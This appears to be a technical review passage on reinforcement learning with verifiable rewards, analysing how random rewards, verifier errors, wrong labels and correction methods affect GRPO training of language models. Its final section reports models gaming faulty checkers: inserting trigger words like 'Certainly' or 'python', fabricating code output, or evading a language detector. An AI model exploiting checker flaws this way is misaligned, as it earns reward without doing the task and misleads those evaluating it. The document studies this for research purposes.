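The runs by Chen and colleagues show that entropy alone doesn't predict performance. Their conclusion that the two have no direct causal relationship is too strong, because making one answer more likely does change accuracy, raising it if the answer is right and lowering it if it is wrong.

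Park and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with correct rewards and 15 combinations of clipping limits. Settings that left entropy higher also tended to give a higher pass@32, but average accuracy showed no clear trend with entropy.

Shao and colleagues' explanation cannot account for all of the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can also improve when its output becomes less concentrated.

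### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how many of a model's rollouts are already right. If $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, a ground-truth reward has a mean of $n/G$. Each correct rollout then scores $1-n/G$ above the mean, and together they score

$$n\left(1-\frac nG\right)=\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

A coin flip gives some of this credit to wrong rollouts and withholds some from right ones. Chen and colleagues define the "damage" as the total that the correct rollouts would have received from a ground-truth reward minus the total that they actually receive. They prove that its expected value is $n(G-n)/G$ and its variance $n(G-n)/4G$. (They leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) For groups of 16, this gives:

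| Correct rollouts | Total from a ground-truth reward | Average total from coin flips | Expected damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models suffer less damage and are therefore more likely to improve. But the expected damage equals the entire gain that a correct reward would have produced, so it is small for a strong model only because the model had little left to learn from a correct reward. Correct rollouts gain nothing on average in any row, so the theoretical model doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

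The damage is also symmetric, so it is exactly the same for a model that gets two of 16 rollouts right as for one that gets 14 right. Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of group. In the first, the number of wrong rollouts the coin rewards is greater than the number of right rollouts it leaves unrewarded, and in the second it is smaller. Strong models have fewer groups of the first kind. But Chen and colleagues' proof shows that the expected damage is $n(G-n)/G$ in both kinds, so having fewer of the first doesn't give strong models an advantage either.

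The variance is more useful because its formula predicts smoother training curves for models that start near 70% accuracy than for those that start near 50%, as Chen and colleagues observed. If every question had the same success rate, though, the standard deviation at 70% would be only about 8% smaller than at 50%. The real difference may be larger because a strong model gets all 16 rollouts right on many questions, and those groups have no variance.

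Random updates can still change a model's average behavior, as the entropy example showed. Mao and colleagues give the general formula. If $f$ is a smooth measure of behavior and $g$ is a random update with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\eta g)-f(\theta)]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\;\Sigma\big).$$

The pushes cancel, but the curvature of $f$ can still cause a net change. Suppose the model has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each update moves the log-odds of the right answer up or down by 0.5 at random. A success rate of 20% becomes 29% or 13%, which averages 21.2%, while a success rate of 80% becomes 78.8% on average. In this example, random updates help on problems the model usually fails and hurt on problems it usually solves, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues propose. Mao and colleagues stress that in general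 the change can be positive or negative.

Mao and colleagues' formula for $\Sigma$ also implies that the gradient variance per prompt is about twice as large with groups of eight rollouts as with groups of 16. This fits another experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which most runs with groups of eight improved, but the runs were less stable and differed more from one another.

### Does contamination explain the gains?

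Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping. Without clipping, the model needed only 100 steps to gain 11 points on MATH-500, going from 65.6% to 76.6%. About 50 steps later, its gradients exploded and the score collapsed. With clipping, which is meant to keep training stable, the model improved without collapsing.

They argue that contamination can't account for such gains, because a Llama model improved more than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated. Their evidence that the Llama model is clean is inconsistent. In an appendix, they describe the Llama and QwQ families as non-contaminated because nobody has reported contamination in them, but in the main text they say that the Llama model's base and teacher show contamination on MATH-500. QwQ-32B is also a poor control, since it is one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

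The comparison shows that contamination doesn't guarantee a gain. But if the test questions were in the training data of both the base model and the teacher, it can't rule out that contamination contributed to the Llama model's gain. Chen and colleagues also point out that the DeepScaleR training problems don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. That doesn't help much, because the concern is that the model was trained on the test questions.

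The starting score raises a separate problem. DeepSeek reported 89.1% on MATH-500 for the same distilled model, with up to 32,768 tokens per response. Chen and colleagues limited its rollouts to 8,192 tokens. A model trained to write long solutions may often reach that limit before finishing, so learning to finish sooner could raise its score by 11 points without making it better at mathematics. Chen and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

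The summary of gains across models is also flawed. It averages six runs per model, but the runs are unclipped for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and clipped for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the distilled Llama model. Differences between the 7-billion-parameter model and the other two could therefore come from clipping as well as from the models' strength.

### Later tests

The strongest evidence against the misalignment model comes from the two OLMo-2 checkpoints that Mao and colleagues trained on the same rollouts with the same coin-flip rewards. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong responses rewarded and correct responses denied a reward, but the later checkpoint improved more. Mao and colleagues accept that misalignment may still matter when each model generates its own rollouts, as in Chen and colleagues' runs.

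In their ordinary training runs, in which each checkpoint did generate its own rollouts, stronger models didn't consistently benefit more. The checkpoint from early mid-training solved only 13.5% of the generated arithmetic problems before training. It gained 26.8 points on average across eight coin-flip runs, mostly because four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10. Random rewards can therefore help a model that is usually wrong, but the effect varies widely even among checkpoints from the same stage of training.

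*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), by Clay and colleagues, repeats the random-reward experiment with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of coin flips. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved again, but OLMo 3 didn't. They propose that random rewards help when the training prompts cover a narrow subject and the model is already likely to answer them correctly, because training then lowers entropy and reinforces those answers.

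To test the effect of the prompts, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 100 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR or 10,000 varied prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved with the mathematics problems, but with the WildChat prompts it improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Still, the rewards were equally uninformative in both cases, and the update rule wasn't enough to produce the gain unless the model was also practising mathematics.

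## How verifier errors change the learning signal

A reward assigned by coin flip carries no information about correctness. Rewards from most real verifiers are partly right, so false positives and false negatives weaken the learning signal but don't remove it.

### Two error rates and one number

Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong response earns a reward, and $f_-$ the false-negative rate, the probability that a right response doesn't. Suppose for now that every wrong response to a prompt has the same chance of a reward, and so does every right one. A right response then earns $1-f_-$ on average and a wrong one earns $f_+$. The difference is

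$$J=(1-f_-)-f_+=1-f_+-f_-.$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. (It has nothing to do with the training objective $J(\theta)$.)

If $r^*$ is the ground-truth reward, the verifier's average reward for a response is $f_++Jr^*$. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the mean reward is $f_++Jp$. Subtracting the mean gives

$$(f_++Jr^*)-(f_++Jp)=J(r^*-p).$$

The constant $f_+$ cancels because right and wrong responses both receive it. This leaves $J$ times the clean value, so the expected update is also $J$ times the clean one.

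If 100 of 400 responses to a problem are right ($p=0.25$), a verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives rewards 80 right responses and 30 wrong ones. More than a quarter of the rewards go to wrong answers, but $J$ is still 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. After subtracting the mean reward of 110/400 = 0.275, right responses average 0.8 − 0.275 = +0.525 and wrong ones average 0.1 − 0.275 = −0.175. An error-free verifier would give +0.75 and −0.25. In the model with two possible answers, the verifier's errors reduce the plain update from 0.1875 to 0.131.

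GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which verifier errors change. In the example, the noisy reward's standard deviation is √(0.275 × 0.725) ≈ 0.447, so the GRPO update is 0.131/0.447 ≈ 0.294, compared with 0.433 for a clean reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the general factor by which errors scale the update, $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the clean and noisy rewards. This factor equals the correlation between the noisy and clean rewards, which is 0.68 in the example.

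The loss is much larger on problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With the same error rates:

| Success probability | Clean GRPO update | Noisy GRPO update | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.0224 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.433 | 0.294 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.352 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.0995 | 0.0171 | 17% |

When correct responses are rare, false positives on the many wrong ones keep the standard deviation of the rewards large. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it loses most of the boost it usually gives a rare success.

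$J$ puts very different rewards on one scale. The two real verifiers in this table are a rule-based checker and a language-model judge, with error rates on MATH-500 from *Checking the Checkers*:

| Reward | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
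| Coin that rewards 90% of responses | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Incorrect label that a fifth of wrong responses match | 20% | 100% | −0.2 |
| Inverted | 100% | 100% | −1 |

Both coins have $J=0$, in line with their expected update of zero. At $J=-1$ it is the clean update with its sign reversed.

### Competing ways to solve a problem

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether verifier errors only slow training or also change where it ends. They grouped a model's responses to a prompt by recurring ways of solving it, called "reasoning modes", and treated each mode as one arm of a bandit. GRPO then works rather like natural selection, with modes that earn above-average reward gaining probability at the expense of the others.

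With one right mode and one wrong mode, the equation follows from the update above. The expected push on the log-odds is $p(1-p)J/\tilde\sigma$, and a small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the success probability rises toward 1 when $J$ is above 0 and falls toward 0 when $J$ is below 0. When $J$ is 0, the probability has no tendency to move.

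With several right modes and $J>0$, the mode that starts out most common eventually takes all the probability. The model samples a common mode more often, so that mode gets a larger total push. In Mroueh's solution, right responses instead keep their relative frequencies. The results differ because Mroueh assumes that each round finds the best policy under a drift penalty, while Rad and colleagues follow small gradient steps without that penalty. Clipping has a negligible effect in the limit of small steps, so their result at $J=0$ doesn't settle the dispute about clipping.

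Rad and colleagues predict that when $J$ is positive, errors slow training but don't change its end result ("rate, not fate"). They estimate that $J=0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps required, but their equation implies a larger delay late in training. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, reducing wrong answers from 10% to 1% takes about four times as long as with a clean reward, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 12 times as long. The delay grows because false negatives keep the reward varying even when the model is nearly always right, so GRPO no longer gives extra weight to the model's rare failures.

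Verifier errors also change the end point of training if there is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues add error rates to Mroueh's recursion and prove that it settles at a lower success probability. In the earlier example with $\beta=2$ and a starting probability of 0.10, the recursion settles near 0.26 without errors and near 0.20 with the error rates used here. Rad and colleagues likewise find that a penalty makes the end point depend on $J$.

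### Flipping the results of code tests

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO, groups of eight and no drift penalty. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped the result at random with chosen probabilities. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table gives single-try accuracy on 594 other problems, where the untrained model scored 12.8%:

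| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 points |

The direction of change matches the sign of $J$. At $J=0$ the reward is a coin flip, and it added almost nothing on this model and task. The equation doesn't explain the size of the collapse at $J=-0.1$, however, because such a small negative $J$ should lower accuracy only slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer responses, which run out of tokens and automatically get zero reward. That would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

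The two runs with $J=0.3$ show that $J$ alone doesn't determine learning speed. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their late-training formula, but that formula predicts faster learning without false negatives, and the run without them did worse. The factor $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ explains the difference better. At $J=0.3$ and a success rate of 12.8%, GRPO keeps 52% of the clean update if all the errors are false negatives, but only 23% if they are all false positives. When most responses are wrong, even a moderate false-positive rate rewards many of them.

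These runs don't show that noisy training eventually catches up. Accuracy was still lower at every lower value of $J$ when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the final result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation closes the gap, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap in accuracy. However, adding rollouts differs from training for longer, because it only makes the estimate of the update more precise, and verifier errors still shrink the update itself.

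The same study found that false negatives did more damage than false positives, the reverse of the coding result. The correlation factor predicts this reversal for problems that a model solves more than half the time. That may not be enough to explain the finding, because the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in Mroueh's experiment started at only 21% on GSM8K.

### Correcting for known error rates

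If the error rates are known, a training program can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. Their "backward" correction changes the reward so that its average equals the ground truth. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same idea and replace the verifier's reward $\tilde r$ with

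$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}.$$

With the rates from the example, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.286 and a reward of 0 to −0.143. The corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a right response and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one. The method requires both error rates. It also divides by $J$, so the corrected rewards become very noisy when $J$ is small.

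Cai and colleagues' "forward" correction instead reweights the update and needs only the false-negative rate. It gives a rewarded response a weight of $f_-$ and an unrewarded one a weight of $-(1-f_-)$, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or $-J$, for a wrong one. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the push against wrong responses, so the update's direction is correct even if that rate is unknown.

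Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the model rechecks about 10% of those answers, and with real verifiers the corrected reward improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule-based reward.

Under the assumptions so far, the noisy update already points in the right direction for each prompt, so a correction can add less than its derivation suggests. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. In standard GRPO, the backward correction has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes the correction's shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes its scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace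 the standard deviation with an estimate of the clean rewards' standard deviation.

They estimated the error rates of two reward models on a fifth of the GSM8K training set, after altering the numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. This gave a $J$ of 0.46 for one reward model and 0.59 for the other. They then trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO:

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Reward corrected | Reward and standard deviation corrected |
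|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the middle column as evidence that correcting the reward alone hurts. But by their own algebra, the first two columns describe the same update, so the differences of −3.7 and +0.8 points probably reflect chance variation between runs. The full correction's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are within that variation. Their largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, is harder to attribute to chance. It came under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. However, a correct answer with altered numbers may not resemble the mistakes a model actually makes, and the false-positive rate could be different for those mistakes.

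### A wrong answer that always passes

The derivation of $J$ requires the chance of a verifier error to depend on nothing about the response except whether it is right. A verifier may accept 10% of wrong responses, for example, but every wrong response must have the same chance of being accepted. Rad and colleagues' random flips meet this condition by design. Egashira and colleagues call such errors random, and they call errors that depend on the query and the response systematic. Many verifier programs make systematic errors because they give the same answer the same verdict every time. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the forward correction failed on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

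Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, gave off-by-one answers to a checker that accepts numbers within 0.01% of the stored answer. The checker rejected all 1,081 for which the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for which it was 10,000 or more. The false-positive rate averaged 16% across the test, but it was 0% in the first group and 100% in the second.

Suppose the right answer is 10,000. The model gives it in 20% of its responses, gives 10,001 in 30%, and gives other wrong answers in 50%. The checker accepts the first two and rejects the rest. It has no false negatives, and its false-positive rate is 30/80 = 37.5%, so $J$ is 0.625. Both 10,000 and 10,001 get a GRPO advantage of +1, and the other wrong answers get −1. If the errors were instead independent of the response, every wrong answer would have an average advantage of −0.25, and training would suppress them all.

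Training therefore removes the other wrong answers and divides their probability between the two accepted ones. If those two keep their ratio, as in Mroueh's solution, the prompt develops like this:

| Stage | 10,000 (right) | 10,001 (wrong) | Other wrong answers | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.63 |
| Later | 32% | 48% | 20% | 71% | 0.29 |
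| End | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy doubles to 40% and then stops rising, although $J$ was positive until the end. In Rad and colleagues' model the result would be worse, because the more common accepted answer is reinforced more strongly, so 10,001 would become more likely relative to 10,000. The false-positive rate also rises during training, so measuring it beforehand underestimates it.

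A high average $J$ does not correct the learning signal on this prompt. If the checker makes no errors on 99 other prompts, the average over all 100 is above 0.99, but GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. Training on the other 99 may improve the model's arithmetic, because it updates the same parameters, but on this prompt 10,001 still gets the same reward as 10,000.

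## Training on wrong labels and faulty tests

Experiments have produced different estimates of how much verifier error RLVR can tolerate. One of the highest comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They inverted the reward on a random share of the training questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, and to 75.85% with none inverted. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model learned nothing.

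The 67-point rise overstates how robust the training was. The Fudan team measured 67.6% for the same untrained model without a chat template, so the starting score of 4.82% probably reflects evaluation settings more than mathematical ability. From the higher baseline, correct rewards added about 8 points and noisy rewards about 4. Tolerance to noise also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted on only 30% of the questions, although $J$ is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

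### Re-checking the incorrect labels

Some of the supposedly wrong labels in Shao and colleagues' incorrect-label experiment were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24 points from training on them, which had seemed to show an even greater tolerance for wrong labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the labels at random and found that eight were correct. Some were valid answers to problems that have several, of which the dataset stores only one. Others equaled the stored answer but were in different notation, so the checker failed to match them.

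To find the remaining correct labels, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared the labels with these lists. GPT-5 then judged the labels that still looked wrong. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. The researchers checked 100 of the final verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. Some correct labels may still have remained, because if only 16.4% of the labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time.

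A small share of correct labels can outweigh a much larger share of wrong ones. Suppose that 40% of rollouts match the label on every problem. If the label is right, the covariance between reward and correctness is 0.4 × 0.6 = +0.24. If the label is wrong and 5% of rollouts give the right answer, the covariance is −0.4 × 0.05 = −0.02. With 16.4% of the labels right, the average is 0.164 × 0.24 − 0.836 × 0.02 ≈ +0.02. The dataset in this example therefore still rewards correctness on balance, even though about five out of six labels are wrong.

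Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the filtered labels. The model scored lower than it did with clean labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It did no better than with a format reward, and when given several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Shao and colleagues had found that training on incorrect labels scored within five points of training on ground truth on MATH-500, and ten points above the format reward.

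The filter may not explain all of this difference, because the training settings differed too. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times that of Shao and colleagues. Zhu and Kang made one update per batch for about 600 steps, while Shao and colleagues made eight per batch for 300 steps. Average accuracy with the wrong labels peaked near step 200 and then declined, so part of the nine-point gap comes from training for longer. Zhu and Kang compared the filtered labels with clean ones. Comparing them with the unfiltered labels under the same settings would have isolated the filter's effect.

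### From a few wrong labels to all of them

Zhu and Kang also mixed clean and wrong labels in different proportions. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points on average at 10% and by 9.8 points at 100%. Responses also became shorter. On AIME, they averaged 1,343 tokens after training on clean labels and 932 after training on wrong ones.

The wrong labels were answers that the model often gave, so it matched them easily. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with clean labels, and its policy entropy was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which rewards reinforce the model's existing mistakes and give it little incentive to explore other answers. Judging by training reward alone, the model with the wrong labels would have seemed to be learning faster.

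A second kind of wrong label did much more damage. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Unlike a coin-flip reward, which doesn't depend on the response, a fixed random label always rewards the same answer to a given problem.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the related point that a label affects training only if the policy can produce rollouts that match it. Most random numbers match no rollout, so most groups produce no update. When one rollout of 16 does match, it gets an advantage of +3.87. Over thousands of problems, these matching rollouts mainly share one feature, ending in a whole number below 1,000 whatever the question. Training on them could plausibly teach the model to guess such numbers, though Zhu and Kang didn't test this.

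They also tested whether better algorithms could compensate for wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, they tried five alternatives to plain GRPO, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Cai and colleagues' forward correction, for which they supplied the true error rate. None of the five improved on plain GRPO by more than two points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. The forward correction failed because a single error rate can't show which problems have wrong labels.

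Several of the algorithms change the clipping rule, but clipping has almost no effect with one update per batch, so we can learn little about it from these runs.

### Human errors in database queries

Labels made from a model's own mistakes are artificial, so Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes people had made. They took 600 examples from the training set of BIRD, a dataset for turning questions in ordinary language into database queries (Text2SQL). One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty example and another checked it. They corrected 372 of the 600 (62%).

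They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected examples, and tested them on a set that had also been corrected. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, the models trained on the original examples still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower.

This is better evidence about ordinary practice than the mathematics runs, because the errors are natural and the models are much larger. The loss also appears in Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so the peculiarities of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain it. But the error rate was very high, and a dataset with a few percent of wrong queries might do little harm.

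### Flipping test results at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (April 2026, later revised). They trained models on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 programs, which gave 48 test results, and the researchers flipped some of these from pass to fail or from fail to pass. They compared four ways of choosing which results to flip. The table shows the best validation scores when the chance of a flip was 10%:

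| What gets flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| Every result for a prompt | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All three results for one program | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Individual results | 85.4% | 87.5% |

The type of noise seems to matter, although Plesner and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that it doesn't. In the table, flips that affected all the programs for a prompt in the same way lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, while flips that affected programs separately lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Some of the settings had only one run, but the pattern is the same in both models.

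One reason is how GRPO computes advantages. Inverting every reward for a prompt changes the sign of each advantage but not its size, so inverting 10% of prompts leaves an average update that is 80% of the clean one (0.9 − 0.1). Flipping 10% of rollout rewards separately also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With rewards of 0 and 1, this leaves about 62% of the clean update for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time. If the model solves a problem in all 16 attempts, there should be no update, and there is still none when the whole group is inverted, because the rewards remain equal. Separate flips make the rewards unequal in 81% of such groups, which then produce updates that are pure noise.

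Plesner and colleagues studied whole-prompt inversion in the most detail, with 33 noisy runs and four clean ones on Qwen3 8B. These scores are averages over two fixed points late in training, which avoids picking each run's best moment:

| Chance of inverting a prompt | Score | Change from clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | – |
| 10% | 88.4% | −0.6 points |
| 20% | 88.4% | −0.6 points |
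| 30% | 87.0% | −2.0 points |
| 40% | 80.6% | −8.4 points |
| 50% | 35.5% | −53.5 points |

The untrained model scored 48.7%. The results up to 30% are impressive, given that the average update at 30% is only 40% of the clean one. But they are imprecise, since the validation set has only 90 problems and the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers also never flipped the reward's penalty for responses without any code, so a model could learn to produce complete programs even when the test results were very noisy.

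A smaller check on graduate-level science questions found no loss at a 30% noise rate. Training without noise had added only six points there, so there was little gain for the noise to reduce.

The most important limitation is that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors whenever a prompt came up again, so the same wrong program might pass once and fail the next time. Real test suites accept the same wrong program every time. The researchers say they haven't established "robustness to persistent biases".

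In one experiment, the researchers replaced the unit tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The smaller judge rarely rejected good code but often accepted bad code. The first version of the paper advised avoiding false positives even if that meant more false negatives. The researchers dropped this advice from the revision because each judge had graded programs from a different model.

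### Comparing wrong labels with inverted rewards

The titles of the two papers contradict each other, but the results don't conflict nearly as much. The next table collects losses relative to clean training from Lv and colleagues, Zhu and Kang, and Plesner and colleagues:

| Error | Task | Error rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inverted for the whole prompt | Code | 10% | 0.6 |
| Reward inverted for single programs | Code | 10% | 3.7 |
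| Wrong label | Mathematics | 10% | 1.5 |
| Reward inverted for the whole prompt | Mathematics | 40% | 3.8 |
| Reward inverted for the whole prompt | Code | 40% | 8.4 |
| Wrong label, with modified algorithms | Mathematics | 50% | 3.1–7.3 |
| Reward inverted for the whole prompt | Code | 50% | 53.5 |
| Wrong label | Mathematics | 100% | 9.8 |

The tasks and models differ, so small differences between rows mean little. At a 10% error rate, the result for wrong labels, which are said to be destructive, falls between the results for two kinds of random noise that are said to be harmless. At 50%, inverted rewards are much worse. Zhu and Kang treat a loss of 1.5 points as evidence that no level of noise is safe, whereas Plesner and colleagues consider a loss of two points good enough.

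It may seem odd that a wrong label does less harm than an inverted reward, but the covariance explains it. Suppose the model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. With the right label, the covariance between reward and correctness is +0.24. With the common wrong answer as the label, it is −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. Inverting the reward gives −0.24. If all the problems are like this one, the averages are:

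| Share of problems with an error | Average with wrong labels | Average with inverted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| 10% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 40% | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| 50% | +0.08 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.08 | −0.24 |

When 50% of rewards are inverted, the correct and inverted rewards cancel out completely, and both Lv and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues found that learning broke down at that rate. Wrong labels mostly remove information, which fits Zhu and Kang's finding that a model trained only on wrong labels performs roughly like one trained to put its answers in a box.

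### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In all these experiments, a response earned an undeserved reward by chance or because of a mistake specific to one problem. Egashira and colleagues instead studied errors that occur whenever a response has a certain property, which a model can learn to produce or avoid.

They used generated sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is available. They then added one fault at a time to the checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. With the exact checker, both models started near 20% and reached about 90%. The faults had these effects:

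| Fault | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of the results for right or for wrong answers, at random | Slower learning |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | Slower learning |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
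| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

False negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo confused the language detector by repeating English words. True accuracy then started to rise for both models. The main exception in the table, as *Checking the Checkers* points out, is that OLMo finished lower with 50% random false negatives.

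*Checking the Checkers* gives final accuracies of 64.3% with the keyword "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the exact checker. A model can start a response with "Certainly" and then do the sum as before. With "python", the models began to write code and make up its output, the same habit that had helped Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, but here the made-up outputs were wrong. Training still favored the keyword because a response containing it always earned the reward, while a response without it earned the reward only if the answer was right.

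Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern, which is the average advantage an exact checker would give to the responses that contain it. In a group of eight responses with two right answers, each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If "python" appears only in four wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If "Certainly" appears in both right responses and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58)/4 ≈ +0.58.

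The researchers tested this measure with many three-token sequences as triggers, using one training run for each. Common sequences with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare sequences with a negative value usually disappeared before they could do harm. Rare ones with a positive value could become more common, because training reinforced them along with the right answers.

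The error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that it accepted, but the models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than when it accepted both. One-sided errors probably teach a model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to make most runs that would have plateaued improve late instead, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger, but combined it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so its steps produced no update and the models learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

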